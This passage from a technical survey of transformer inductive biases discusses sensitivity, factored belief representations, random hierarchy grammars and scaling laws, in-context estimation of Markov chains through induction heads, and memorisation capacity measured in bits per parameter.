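Sensitivity could still matter through the order of learning. If transformers begin with functions in which each symbol has a separate effect, a table gives them little to begin with. For a random table over K symbols whose histories are equally common, a sum of separate effects can capture only this share of the variance between rows:

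(n−1)(K−1) / (K^(n−1) − 1)

At n = 2 the share is 100%, because there is only one symbol. With eight symbols, it is 4% at n = 4 and 0.1% at n = 6. Such small shares would explain why transformers start learning slowly, but not the limit on what they eventually learn. At n = 4 with 16 symbols, the share is only 1%, yet the transformers removed most of the loss that a uniform guess would have, so they must have learned how particular combinations of symbols behave.

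Sensitivity therefore explains why a transformer predicts unseen rows poorly, but not by itself why it can learn short tables but not long ones. That difference is more likely due to table size, the amount of data per row, short training and high local entropy.

A direct test would keep the number of rows fixed. A table of 32,768 random binary labels can have histories of five symbols from an alphabet of 8, three symbols from an alphabet of 32, or fifteen bits. If sensitivity itself matters, the fifteen-bit version should be the hardest. If only the number of rows and observations matters, all three should be about equally hard.

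### Simple in which description?

The three versions of that table contain the same information written in different ways. This raises a general objection to the claim that transformers prefer simple functions, because any function can look simple or complicated depending on how it is described.

Parity, the standard example, has the highest possible sensitivity, but a two-state automaton or a very short program can compute it. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that an automaton needs more states for the parity of a few selected bits than for the parity of all of them. A circuit, however, needs fewer gates for the selected bits. Hahn and Rofin add that parity has simple descriptions even in formalisms designed to describe transformers, such as the programming language RASP.

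A change of encoding can also reverse which of two functions is more sensitive. Suppose we replace each bit of a string with the parity of all the bits up to and including it. The parity of the original string is now the last bit, so its sensitivity is 1. The second bit of the original string had sensitivity 1, but it is now the parity of the first two bits, so its sensitivity is 2.

One reply is that the transformer receives its input in a fixed encoding, as a particular string of symbols. Hahn and Rofin derive the role of sensitivity from what attention and layer normalisation do to those symbols. On this view, the preference for low sensitivity depends on both the network and the encoding, and we can still meaningfully compare transformers and LSTMs on the same strings.

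Kövér and colleagues examine whether transformers favour low sensitivity only because most functions have it. They calculate that a uniformly random Boolean function on long strings has about a 63% probability of having at least one string of sensitivity zero. For a random transformer, the probability is 100%. Re-encoding the strings does not change the 63% figure, since a random function remains random when its inputs are rearranged, so the difference comes from the transformer.

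Neither reply shows that low sensitivity is a general measure of simplicity, or that preferring it always helps. No learning method is best on all possible tasks (the no-free-lunch theorem), so whether a preference helps depends on the data. Bhattamishra and colleagues expect a preference for low sensitivity to suit practical language tasks, because a label such as the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney and colleagues argue that most complexity measures are too coarse to distinguish one architecture from another. In their experiments, GeLU did better on language and code while ReLU did better on mathematics, a difference that a general preference for simplicity would not predict.

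## Sources built from hidden parts that contexts share

Histories in the earlier languages share things that are easy to see, such as symbols or an automaton state. But contexts can also share parts that no symbol shows directly, as two sentences can have the same grammatical structure without a word in common. A learner has to discover these parts before it can use them. Researchers have studied what transformers represent after learning such sources, how much data the learning takes, and how much the shared parts can help.

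### Several hidden processes at once

A hidden Markov model is a probabilistic automaton whose symbols don't reveal its state. To predict the next symbol, an observer can at best keep a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol:

new belief = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b is the old belief, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. With three states, the belief has two free numbers, because the three probabilities sum to one.

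Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied sources in which several hidden processes run side by side and each token encodes the outputs of all of them. A learner could track such a source jointly, with a probability for every combination of states, or it could keep a separate belief about the state of each process, which Shai and colleagues call the factored form. Each added process multiplies the size of the joint form but only adds to the size of the factored form. For five processes with three states each, the joint form needs 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, and the factored form needs 5 × 2 = 10.

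The separate form can lose information. Suppose there are two parts, each in state A or B. If there is a 50% chance that both are in A and a 50% chance that both are in B, each part has a 50% chance of being in A. The same is true if all four combinations are equally likely. The separate form is the same in both cases, although they can lead to different predictions.

Shai and colleagues prove that nothing is lost if the beliefs start out independent and the parts are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once the token is known, the belief about each part can be updated without using the beliefs about the others. T(x) is then the tensor product of one matrix per part, so each of its entries is a product of one entry from each of those matrices.

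### Which form transformers learn

In the experiments, three of the five parts were hidden Markov models with three states, each emitting one of three sub-symbols. The other two parts, which each emitted one of four sub-symbols, were processes that no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. Their beliefs also have two free numbers each, so the totals of 242 and 10 still hold. Each token combined one sub-symbol from every part, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The transformer's input was only the token numbers, which don't show which sub-symbols two tokens, such as 12 and 347, have in common.

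Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on strings of eight tokens and counted how many directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the vectors after the last layer. The joint form would need 135 directions by this measure, and the separate form would need 10. The count was about 100 before training and settled at 11. The directions for different parts were also nearly perpendicular. The learned token vectors varied in about 12 directions, which is the number of degrees of freedom in the sub-symbols (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3), so the transformer had also learned the sub-symbols.

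The vectors in the main experiment had only 120 coordinates, too few for the joint form. A larger version with 480 coordinates had room for the joint form but still learned the separate one. Both forms allow perfect predictions on this source, so the result meets the definition of an inductive bias.

Part of this bias may come from the output layer. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of five sub-symbol probabilities, so its logit can be a sum of five terms. Such logits vary in at most 12 directions. The last layer only has to supply those directions, so finding about 11 there doesn't prove that earlier layers also track each part separately. The token vectors are better evidence because they show the same division at the network's input.

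### When the parts are dependent

Some kinds of dependence between parts still allow each part to be represented separately without error. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the parts in a chain, so that each part's behaviour depended on the sub-symbols of the parts before it. Each token still revealed all the sub-symbols, so the parts remained conditionally independent given the tokens, and the transformer again used about 10 directions.

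To make the separate form inexact, they replaced each token with a random other token with probability ε. Suppose a token suggests that the first part is in state A and the second is in state B. Both suggestions are informative if the token is genuine, and neither is if it is random. The observer doesn't know which is the case, so its beliefs about the two parts become correlated, and the separate form discards that correlation.

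At every noise level from 0.1% to 50%, the transformers' vectors first narrowed to about 10 directions, within hundreds of updates. At noise levels up to ε = 0.05, they stayed close to the separate form for the rest of training. At ε = 0.1 and above, they gradually spread into more directions and the transformers' predictions improved, so the separate form had been limiting their accuracy. Even then, the final vectors resembled the separate form more than the joint one.

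Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward the separate form and leave it only when the loss keeps penalizing it. A simpler explanation for the noisy runs is that separate beliefs may provide most of the possible reduction in loss, and gradient training tends to pick up large gains first. Transformers would then learn the correlations later because the correlations reduce the loss less, even without a bias against them. To distinguish the two explanations, one could train transformers on a source where the correlations reduce the loss as much as the separate beliefs do.

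Recurrent networks seem to have the same preference in a weaker form. Simple recurrent networks with 32 coordinates also needed about 10 directions, but those with 64 needed about 16, and LSTMs used more than 10 even with 32 coordinates. All of them stayed much closer to the separate form than to the joint one. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference from transformers comes from the architecture or from the course of training.

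These experiments studied representation and did not measure how much data the transformers needed. A table with a separate entry for each history would need far more data than any training run supplies, since there are about 3 × 10^18 possible histories of seven tokens. But the joint form would also avoid such a table, because it too maps many histories to similar beliefs.

### Different strings for the same hidden symbol

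The random hierarchy model lets us calculate how much less data a learner needs when contexts share hidden parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* introduced this family of random grammars in 2023. In each grammar, a hidden symbol at the top of a tree produces a short group of hidden symbols, each of these produces another group, and so on down to the lowest level, which is the visible string.

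Suppose the hidden symbol A can produce "ab" or "cd", and B can produce "ac" or "db". Then "ab" and "cd" are synonyms because they stand for the same hidden symbol, even though they share no letters. "ab" and "ac" differ in only one letter but stand for different symbols. A learner that relied only on a preference for low sensitivity would tend to group "ab" with "ac" instead of "cd".

In general, each level has v symbols, and each hidden symbol can produce m different groups of s symbols, drawn at random. No two hidden symbols share a group. With L levels, the strings have s^L symbols. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last symbol of such strings from the others. One of their settings has v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, so the strings have eight symbols. Generating a string takes one choice among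 32 top symbols and seven choices among 8 groups, so there are 32 × 8^7, or about 67 million, different strings.

### How correlations reveal synonyms

A learner can find the synonyms without ever seeing a hidden symbol. If a pair elsewhere in the string comes from A, the last symbol depends on that pair only through A:

p(last symbol | "ab") = p(last symbol | A) = p(last symbol | "cd")

Synonyms therefore have the same correlations with the last symbol. Pairs from different hidden symbols usually have different correlations, because the rules are random. A learner can group the pairs by these correlations and treat each group as one hidden symbol. It then has a string half as long, from a grammar with one fewer level, and can repeat the procedure. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) lists this bottom-up order of learning among the model's predictions.

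The grouping works only if the sample is large enough for the correlations to stand out from chance. Let ℓ be the number of levels one has to climb from two symbols to reach their common ancestor. For large v, Cagnetta and Wyart find that the typical correlation between the two symbols is

C_ℓ ≈ √[(1 − m/v^(s−1)) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))]

Each additional level divides the correlation by m, because another random choice of rule intervenes on each side of the tree. In a sample of P strings, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√(v²P). Setting the two equal gives the number of strings at which correlations at level ℓ become visible:

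P_ℓ ≈ v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

A learner that counts has to see every string that the relevant part of the tree can produce at least once. With s = 2, there are v m^(2^ℓ−1) such strings. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of levels in the first formula, but it roughly doubles with each level in the second. For v = 32 and m = 8, the formulas give these values:

| Earlier symbols used | Strings needed to see the correlations | Different strings to memorise | Average number of possible last symbols |
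|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 16,000 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 67 million | 1.7 |
| 15 (with a fourth level) | 89 million | 10^15 | 1.4 |

For short contexts, finding the hidden symbols takes at least as much data as memorising. With seven earlier symbols, it takes about a fiftieth of the data that memorising needs, and with fifteen, about a ten-millionth. These are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out constant factors. For example, estimating probabilities by counting would require seeing most strings several times.

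Cagnetta and Wyart tested these predictions on three-layer transformers, averaging over eight random grammars and starting points. As the training set grew, the test loss fell in steps that agreed with the predicted thresholds. Between steps, the loss matched that of learners that use one, three or seven earlier symbols. With a shorter context window, the loss stopped falling sooner, so the later improvements came from using more distant symbols. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the string, also learned in steps.

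### Sharing that leaves no trace

This saving depends on the correlations. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports an earlier finding on a related task, predicting the top symbol of the tree. In a grammar designed so that synonyms have no correlation with the answer, the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the string. Such a grammar has just as much shared structure, but simple statistics can't detect it. Parity has the same property, since no single bit is correlated with the answer.

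The number of examples needed also depends on the network's depth. According to the same paper, shallow networks need exponentially many examples even on ordinary random hierarchies, while deep networks need a number proportional to m^L times the number of classes. With m = 8, three levels and 32 classes, that is about 16,000 of the 67 million possible strings. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) attributes the number of examples needed mainly to the longest path between a group of symbols and the target, because the signal that identifies synonyms weakens with distance.

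*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves part of this account for deep convolutional networks. From strings and labels alone, each layer can learn a substitute for one level's rules that is good enough for the network to learn the whole hierarchy. The fixed tree is a stronger simplification, since real sentences vary in length and shape. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes it by allowing groups of two or three symbols, so strings with L levels have between 2^L and 3^L symbols.

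The step-like learning curves show that transformers can use a hierarchy when it is the only good explanation and its correlations are detectable. None of this shows that transformers favor hierarchies over other explanations. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical grammar fit the training data, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

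### From random grammars to real text

The relation between data and usable context might also hold for natural language, where nobody knows the hidden rules. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used it to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as its training set grows. Their theory needs two exponents measured from the corpus, β and γ. Correlations between tokens a distance n apart weaken roughly as n^(−β), and the gap between the entropy of the next token given n tokens of context and its limit H_∞ shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

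Chance correlations in a corpus of P tokens have a size of about P^(−1/2). Correlations at distance n therefore stand out only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), so a model can use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it uses all the tokens within this distance well, its remaining excess loss is the entropy gap at that distance:

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
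|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short synthetic stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

By these exponents, ten times as much text reduces the excess loss by about 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch to test the predictions. The measured exponents agreed with the predicted range for all eight points of the WikiText learning curve and up to ten of the first twelve points on TinyStories.

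The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the measurement of γ is not fully independent of the models. Counting can't estimate the entropy after long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues took γ from the losses of transformers trained on the most data. They checked it against other kinds of language model, which gave matching curves. The test also covers only a few tens of tokens of usable context, far less than commercial models have.

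The important assumption for shared structure is that a model quickly learns to use all the tokens within its usable distance. On TinyStories, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens did approach its limit faster than the overall loss fell. A table with a separate row for each context could not do this, because the number of rows grows exponentially with context length. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore expect n-gram models, shallow networks and methods with fixed features to have worse exponents on text, though they did not train these to check.

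They do not expect the advantage to be unique to transformers. Other deep networks may have the same exponents, and some do better on random hierarchies. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares transformers with convolutional networks, which can learn these grammars from less data. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks treating every position alike. The grammar's rules are also the same at every position, so a convolutional network doesn't have to learn them separately for each one. As with the neural n-gram model on dense languages, a simpler network can beat the transformer when its built-in sharing matches the source.

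### A limit for tables and a rate for transformers

The saving in the random hierarchy model comes from an estimate of when correlations become visible. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proves bounds for a different source, meant to resemble a collection of documents. Each document has its own hidden context, which makes certain words more likely throughout the document. For example, a context of friends meeting in a bar makes words like "beer" more likely.

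If the next-token probabilities depend on the last r tokens in an arbitrary way that differs between documents, reading other documents doesn't help a learner, because their next-token probabilities are unrelated. With a vocabulary of W tokens there are W^r possible histories, so each occurs about T/W^r times on average in a document of T tokens. The learner's error, measured as the expected KL divergence, then falls no faster than about W^r/T. Kong and colleagues cite a stronger limit of about W^(r+1)/T. With W = 30,000 and r = 2 there are 900 million histories, so nearly all of them are missing from any document of realistic length.

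The limit applies to every learner, including transformers, so it gives another check on the random n-gram tables with histories of five symbols. With about 2 million training symbols per table, W^(r+1)/T is about 8 per symbol for an alphabet of 16, which exceeds the loss of a uniform guess. For an alphabet of 8, it is about 0.13 per symbol, or about 5 over a string of forty symbols. Ignoring constant factors, this supports the earlier conclusion that a lack of data can't explain the transformers' failure on the 8-symbol table.

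To do better, a learner needs structure to exploit. Kong and colleagues assume that the logit of each possible next token w is a sum of two terms:

logit of w = g(last r₁ tokens) · φ₁(w) + h(last r₂ tokens) · φ₂(w)

The dot means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ give each token two vectors, of lengths m₁ and m₂, and g and h depend on the earlier tokens only through these vectors. All documents share g, which captures general regularities of the language, while a new h is drawn for each document and captures that document's context. Within each document, this is a shared-feature distribution, and its logits have rank at most m₁ + m₂.

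The argument relies mainly on two further assumptions. First, g and h are smooth, so histories made of similar tokens have similar next-token probabilities. For example, "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should have similar continuations. Second, the context vectors φ₂ are spread almost evenly over a sphere, so most tokens have close neighbours. The model also bounds the logits, so no token can be much less likely than the average one. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since most tokens are practically impossible in most places.

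### The rate with shared structure

With n training documents, a suitable transformer then has an expected error of at most about

W/n + n^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + m₁r₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + (m₂−1)r₂)) + W^(−2β₂/(m₂−1))

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here β₁ and β₂ measure the smoothness of g and h. The first term is the cost of learning the token vectors, the second that of learning g from all the documents, and the third that of inferring h from the current document. The last term arises because there are only W tokens to fill the sphere.

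The bound no longer contains W^r. If the vectors have length 3, the histories have two tokens and both smoothness values are 1, the bound becomes W/n + n^(−1/4) + T^(−1/3) + 1/W. The only term that grows with the vocabulary is W/n, which shrinks as the number of documents n increases. Making each document eight times as long halves the third term, regardless of vocabulary size.

But the improvement depends heavily on the length of the vectors. If m₁ is 50 instead of 3, the second term becomes n^(−1/51), and halving it takes about 2 × 10^15 times as many documents. Kong and colleagues suggest that additional structure in g could avoid this, for instance if g depended on only a few combinations of its inputs. They also point out that classical counting methods remain optimal for a small, fixed vocabulary without smoothness. Smoothness has little meaning in that case, because one can draw a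 smooth function through any finite table.

The proof constructs a transformer with two attention layers that reaches the rate. At each position, the first layer gathers the vectors of the preceding tokens. The second finds earlier places in the document where the preceding tokens had similar vectors, and averages the vectors of the tokens that followed, weighting closer matches more heavily. An n-gram counter does the same with exact matches only.

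The limit for arbitrary tables applies to every method, but Kong and colleagues prove the faster rate only for transformers and don't show that other networks fail to reach it. They also assume that training finds the transformer with the lowest possible training loss in a given class. The theorem does not bound the additional error of an imperfectly trained transformer, so it remains unproven that gradient training would find a solution this good.

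## Random tables shown in the prompt

The transformer in Kong and colleagues' proof learns part of each distribution from the document it is processing. If a source draws a new random table for every training sequence, storing any one table in the weights is useless because it is never reused. A transformer can still predict well if it estimates the table from the sequence, with its parameters fixed. Small transformers do this in-context learning almost perfectly when the tables are small.

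### A new Markov chain in every sequence

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so the table has one row for each symbol. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without feedforward layers on such chains, mostly with two or three symbols. For each sequence, they drew a new chain, with each row drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions.

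Suppose the sequence so far is "abacabba" and the transformer has to predict what follows the final a. Edelman and colleagues give a construction in which the first layer copies the preceding symbol into each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | c | a | b | b | a |
| Copied by the first layer | – | a | b | a | c | a | b | b |

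The second layer compares the current symbol, a, with the copied symbols. They match at positions 2, 4 and 6, so attention puts a third of its weight on each. The symbols at those positions are b, c and b, so their average is 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c, which is how often each has followed a so far. This pair of layers is an induction head, and it does not depend on the probabilities of a particular chain.

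### Why the best predictor adds one to each count

The raw frequencies assign zero probability to a following itself, which is too confident after three observations. The best prediction follows from how Edelman and colleagues drew the rows. Let p_i be the unknown probability that symbol i follows a, let c_i be the number of times it has done so, and let N be the sum of these counts. The probability of the observed continuations is the product of p_i^(c_i) over all symbols i. All rows were equally likely in advance, so by Bayes' rule the density of each possible row given the observations is proportional to this product.

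A prediction q has an expected log-loss of −Σ E[p_j] log q_j, where E is the average over the possible rows with these new weights. The loss is smallest when q_j = E[p_j], which is

E[p_j] = ∫ p_j Π p_i^(c_i) dp / ∫ Π p_i^(c_i) dp

With k symbols, the integral in the denominator equals Π c_i! / (N + k − 1)!. The extra p_j in the numerator raises both c_j and N by one, so nearly everything cancels:

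E[p_j] = (c_j + 1) / (N + k)

This is add-λ smoothing with λ = 1. In the example, it gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. The formula doesn't use the other rows because they are independent of this one. Edelman and colleagues drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run frequencies, which makes the formula slightly inexact for short sequences.

Smoothed counting over the training data beat the transformers on Svete and colleagues' larger fixed tables. Here the transformers learn to do nearly the same calculation on the prompt.

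### How the counting appears

The transformers go through the same stages as those in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, from uniform predictions to single-symbol frequencies and then to pairs. After a long plateau at the single-symbol stage, the loss drops suddenly and ends close to that of the ideal predictor. The final attention patterns match the construction. This last drop in loss never happens with a one-layer transformer.

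The plateau seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which single-symbol frequencies carry no information, the models learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original chains. In a simplified model, they found that the first layer gets a useful training signal only after the second has begun to match symbols. Transformers also learned in stages with n = 3, where the next symbol depends on the last two. Those with three heads per layer came close to the ideal predictor, but those with one head did no better than a predictor that counts pairs.

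Counting of this kind doesn't require attention. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) proves that a simplified version of Mamba, a recurrent network, can reproduce smoothed counting exactly for any Markov chain with finitely many symbols, provided each symbol depends only on the one before it. The theorem concerns what the network can represent.

### Random automata in the prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used a harder source. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one random automaton with up to 12 states and 18 symbols, and prompts average about 380 symbols. The automata in the test prompts never appear in training. One to four symbols can follow each state, with equal probability, and the model has to infer from the strings which symbols those are.

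Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers with nine other networks, including LSTMs, Mamba and convolutional models. Transformers did clearly better than the others at every training set size. Most of the other networks did worse than counting within the prompt unless they had a lot of training data. No network did well with a single layer.

The attention patterns suggest why transformers did so well. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, two early layers attend to the preceding symbol, so each position receives information about the two symbols before it. The fifth layer attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. This makes it an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches longer histories. It attends to positions with matching symbols whether or not the automaton was in the same state there.

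Akyürek and colleagues then added fixed n-gram heads, which match the last one, two and three symbols, to two of the weaker networks, RetNet and GLA. These networks replace ordinary attention with recurrent alternatives that need less compute. The table gives results for 2,500 training prompts. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is how often the symbol with the highest predicted probability is a possible next symbol.

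| Model | Distance from the true language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.203 | 92.6% |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 80.0% |
| RetNet with n-gram heads | 0.217 | 94.0% |
| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA with n-gram heads | 0.207 | 94.6% |

The n-gram heads close almost the whole gap, which is good evidence that the two networks lacked the ability to match recent symbols. On real text, adding these heads to language models with 340 million parameters also lowered perplexity, from 16.96 to 15.82 for a transformer and from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA.

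The transformers' predictions also resemble smoothed n-gram estimates. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small network to combine only the symbol frequencies in the prompt, counted overall and after the last one and two symbols. Over the first 100 symbols of the prompts, the average distance between its predictions and those of a 12-layer transformer was 0.16, compared with 0.11 between two transformers with different random starting values. The distance from the transformer was 0.21 for ordinary trigram counting and 0.31 for an algorithm for inferring the automaton.

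The figure of 0.36 for the true language does not mean the transformer ignored the automaton, because no method can know the language early in a prompt, and nobody has an efficient way to compute the ideal predictor for this source. Akyürek and colleagues could also use the transformers' internal vectors to tell whether two positions shared an automaton state, and this worked better than with other networks' vectors. Counting explains most of the predictions, but perhaps not everything the transformers compute.

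### Memorising a set of tables or counting

If the training sequences come from a limited set of tables, a transformer can store the whole set and use the prompt only to identify the right one. Suppose the set has two equally likely tables, and b follows a with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A single observation of "ab" makes the first table nine times as likely as the second, so the best estimate of the probability of b after the next a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Add-one counting with two symbols gives only 2/3. But if the probability is 0.7 in a new table, the memorising predictor soon settles on 0.9, while counting approaches 0.7.

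Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, varied the training set from 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols. With few chains, two-layer transformers predicted well only on chains from the set. At about 64 chains, their error on new chains fell abruptly, and with more chains it nearly matched their error on the training chains. With 128 chains, the transformers learned to count after about 600 training steps, but with further training they got worse on new chains as they shifted to memorising.

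The number of chains at which behaviour changes depends on the model and the source. When Park and colleagues made the vectors four times as long, counting appeared only with about 1,024 chains or more. With two symbols, counting almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. The two-symbol case is less informative, though, because such a chain has only two free numbers. 2,048 chains cover the possibilities so densely that a new chain is nearly always close to a memorised one.

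Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in a similar setting with ten symbols:

| Chains in the training set | What the transformer learns |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | memorises |
| about 94 to 7,000 | counts first, then memorises |
| more than about 7,000 | counts |

The lower threshold depends on which of two circuits forms first. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Near 94 chains, the random starting values determined which circuit formed first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the counting circuit alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the transformer the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

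The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all the symbol pairs in the prompt into one vector, which identifies the chain. A feedforward layer then turns this vector and the current symbol into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the transformer predicted from the other chain's table. In a simplified model, the feedforward layer and the length of the vector mostly determined how many chains it could store.

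The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long memorising took in smaller sets. A second estimate, based on the share of chains memorised, is about 5,000. That share begins to fall at about 256 chains, which together contain 256 × 90 = 23,040 free numbers. Transformers can therefore store many arbitrary probabilities in their weights, although far fewer than the 229,000 in Svete and colleagues' 8-symbol table with n = 6.

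*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same shifts as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising becomes more complex with each added task, while counting stays equally complex. Memorising also has the lower loss on the training tasks, and this advantage adds up over training until it outweighs the extra complexity. The paper's formula, which has three fitted parameters, predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly on simpler in-context tasks, including conditions not used for the fit. It also predicts that the time until memorising returns grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which agrees with Gibson and colleagues' measurements.

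The formula assumes a preference for simple solutions, so its success is not independent evidence of that preference. Gibson and colleagues moved the threshold by slowing one circuit, which changed neither the complexity of the two solutions nor their final losses. This suggests that the trade-off leaves out something that affects the threshold.

All these studies classify a transformer by comparing its predictions with those of ideal predictors, but different beliefs about the table can lead to the same prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had transformers generate many long continuations of each prompt and estimated the table from each completed sequence. The spread of these estimates shows which tables the transformer treats as plausible. For a coin with an unknown bias, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, the estimates closely followed the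 exact Bayesian posterior, whose mean is the add-one value (5 + 1)/(32 + 2) = 0.18. This measure also showed the shift to counting with more tasks and the later return to memorising, including for Markov chains.

### The procedure in the weights, the numbers in the prompt

A transformer can learn to count from a single table if the table's symbols are relabelled at random for each sequence. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) found that transformers trained on one random chain with 30 symbols quickly memorised it. With relabelling, transformers trained on the same chain learned to estimate new chains about as well as if every training sequence had come from a new chain. A stored table is of little use when there are 30!, or about 3 × 10^32, ways to relabel the symbols, whereas averaging what followed the current symbol works under every labelling.

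In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry to build a theory of training. For a class of tasks that includes in-context n-grams, they prove that if the parameters of an attention-only transformer start in a certain small subspace, gradient training keeps them there. The directions in this subspace correspond to simple operations such as matching a symbol or moving back one position. There is only experimental evidence that training approaches the subspace when the parameters start elsewhere.

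The learned procedure is only partly general, because the weights also adapt to the kind of table seen in training. Lepage and colleagues trained standard transformers on chains where a few continuations dominate each row. These models did much worse when the probabilities were more even, and they also did worse on chains with fewer symbols. Giving the symbols new random vectors in each sequence made a larger transformer more robust, and it could then estimate chains with more than twice as many symbols as those in training.

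Counting also fits the definition of a shared-feature distribution if we treat the whole prompt as the history. Let the features be log(c_j + 1) for each possible next symbol j, where c_j is how often j has followed the current symbol. Let the output matrix copy each feature into the logit for its symbol. Softmax then returns (c_j + 1)/(N + k) exactly. The same formula applies to every prompt, however arbitrary the chain that produced it, so success on this task is consistent with a preference for shared features.

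A transformer can output next-symbol probabilities that follow no pattern and that it never saw in training, as long as the prompt contains enough examples to estimate them. The failure on Svete and colleagues' large tables therefore doesn't mean that transformers can't handle arbitrary distributions in general, since those transformers had to store the numbers in their weights.

These results also don't show that a prompt would make such large tables easy to learn. A chain with ten symbols has 90 free numbers and one with 30 has 870, and the longest training sequences in Lepage and colleagues' experiments had 1,000 symbols. A prompt would need about 2 million symbols to show each history of the 8-symbol table with n = 6 as often as Svete and colleagues' training data did. The transformer would also have to match five preceding symbols at once, whereas the transformers studied by Edelman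 and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues matched one or two.

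## Arbitrary facts in the weights and in added lookup tables

A transformer that counts within its prompt only has to store a procedure in its weights, but Svete and colleagues' transformers had to store the whole table, and they failed on large tables. Either transformers can't store that many arbitrary associations, or they need much longer training than those runs provided. Measurements of how much transformers can memorise support the second explanation for the 8-symbol table with n = 6.

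### Memorising random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities, so the strings had no shared features to learn. The first few tokens usually identify a string, so the training set is like a huge table in which nearly every history has one correct next token, chosen at random.

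They measured memorisation in bits. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens carries 704. If a trained model gives every token of a string a probability of 1/2, encoding the string with the model takes 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640.

As the training set grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. This maximum, the model's capacity, was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when Morris and colleagues trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit precision, so doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter added little capacity. The largest model in these measurements, with 6.9 million parameters, stored 25 million bits in 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

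Training ran for a million updates on 2,048 strings each. Each string came up about 57,000 times when the set had 36,000 strings, but only about 256 times when it had 8 million. On the set of 8 million, the model stored little more than half as much as it did on smaller sets. Morris and colleagues expect that the amount stored would have kept rising with more training.

The measured capacity also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and finds only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Both figures measure what training achieved, so neither is an upper limit on what a transformer can hold.

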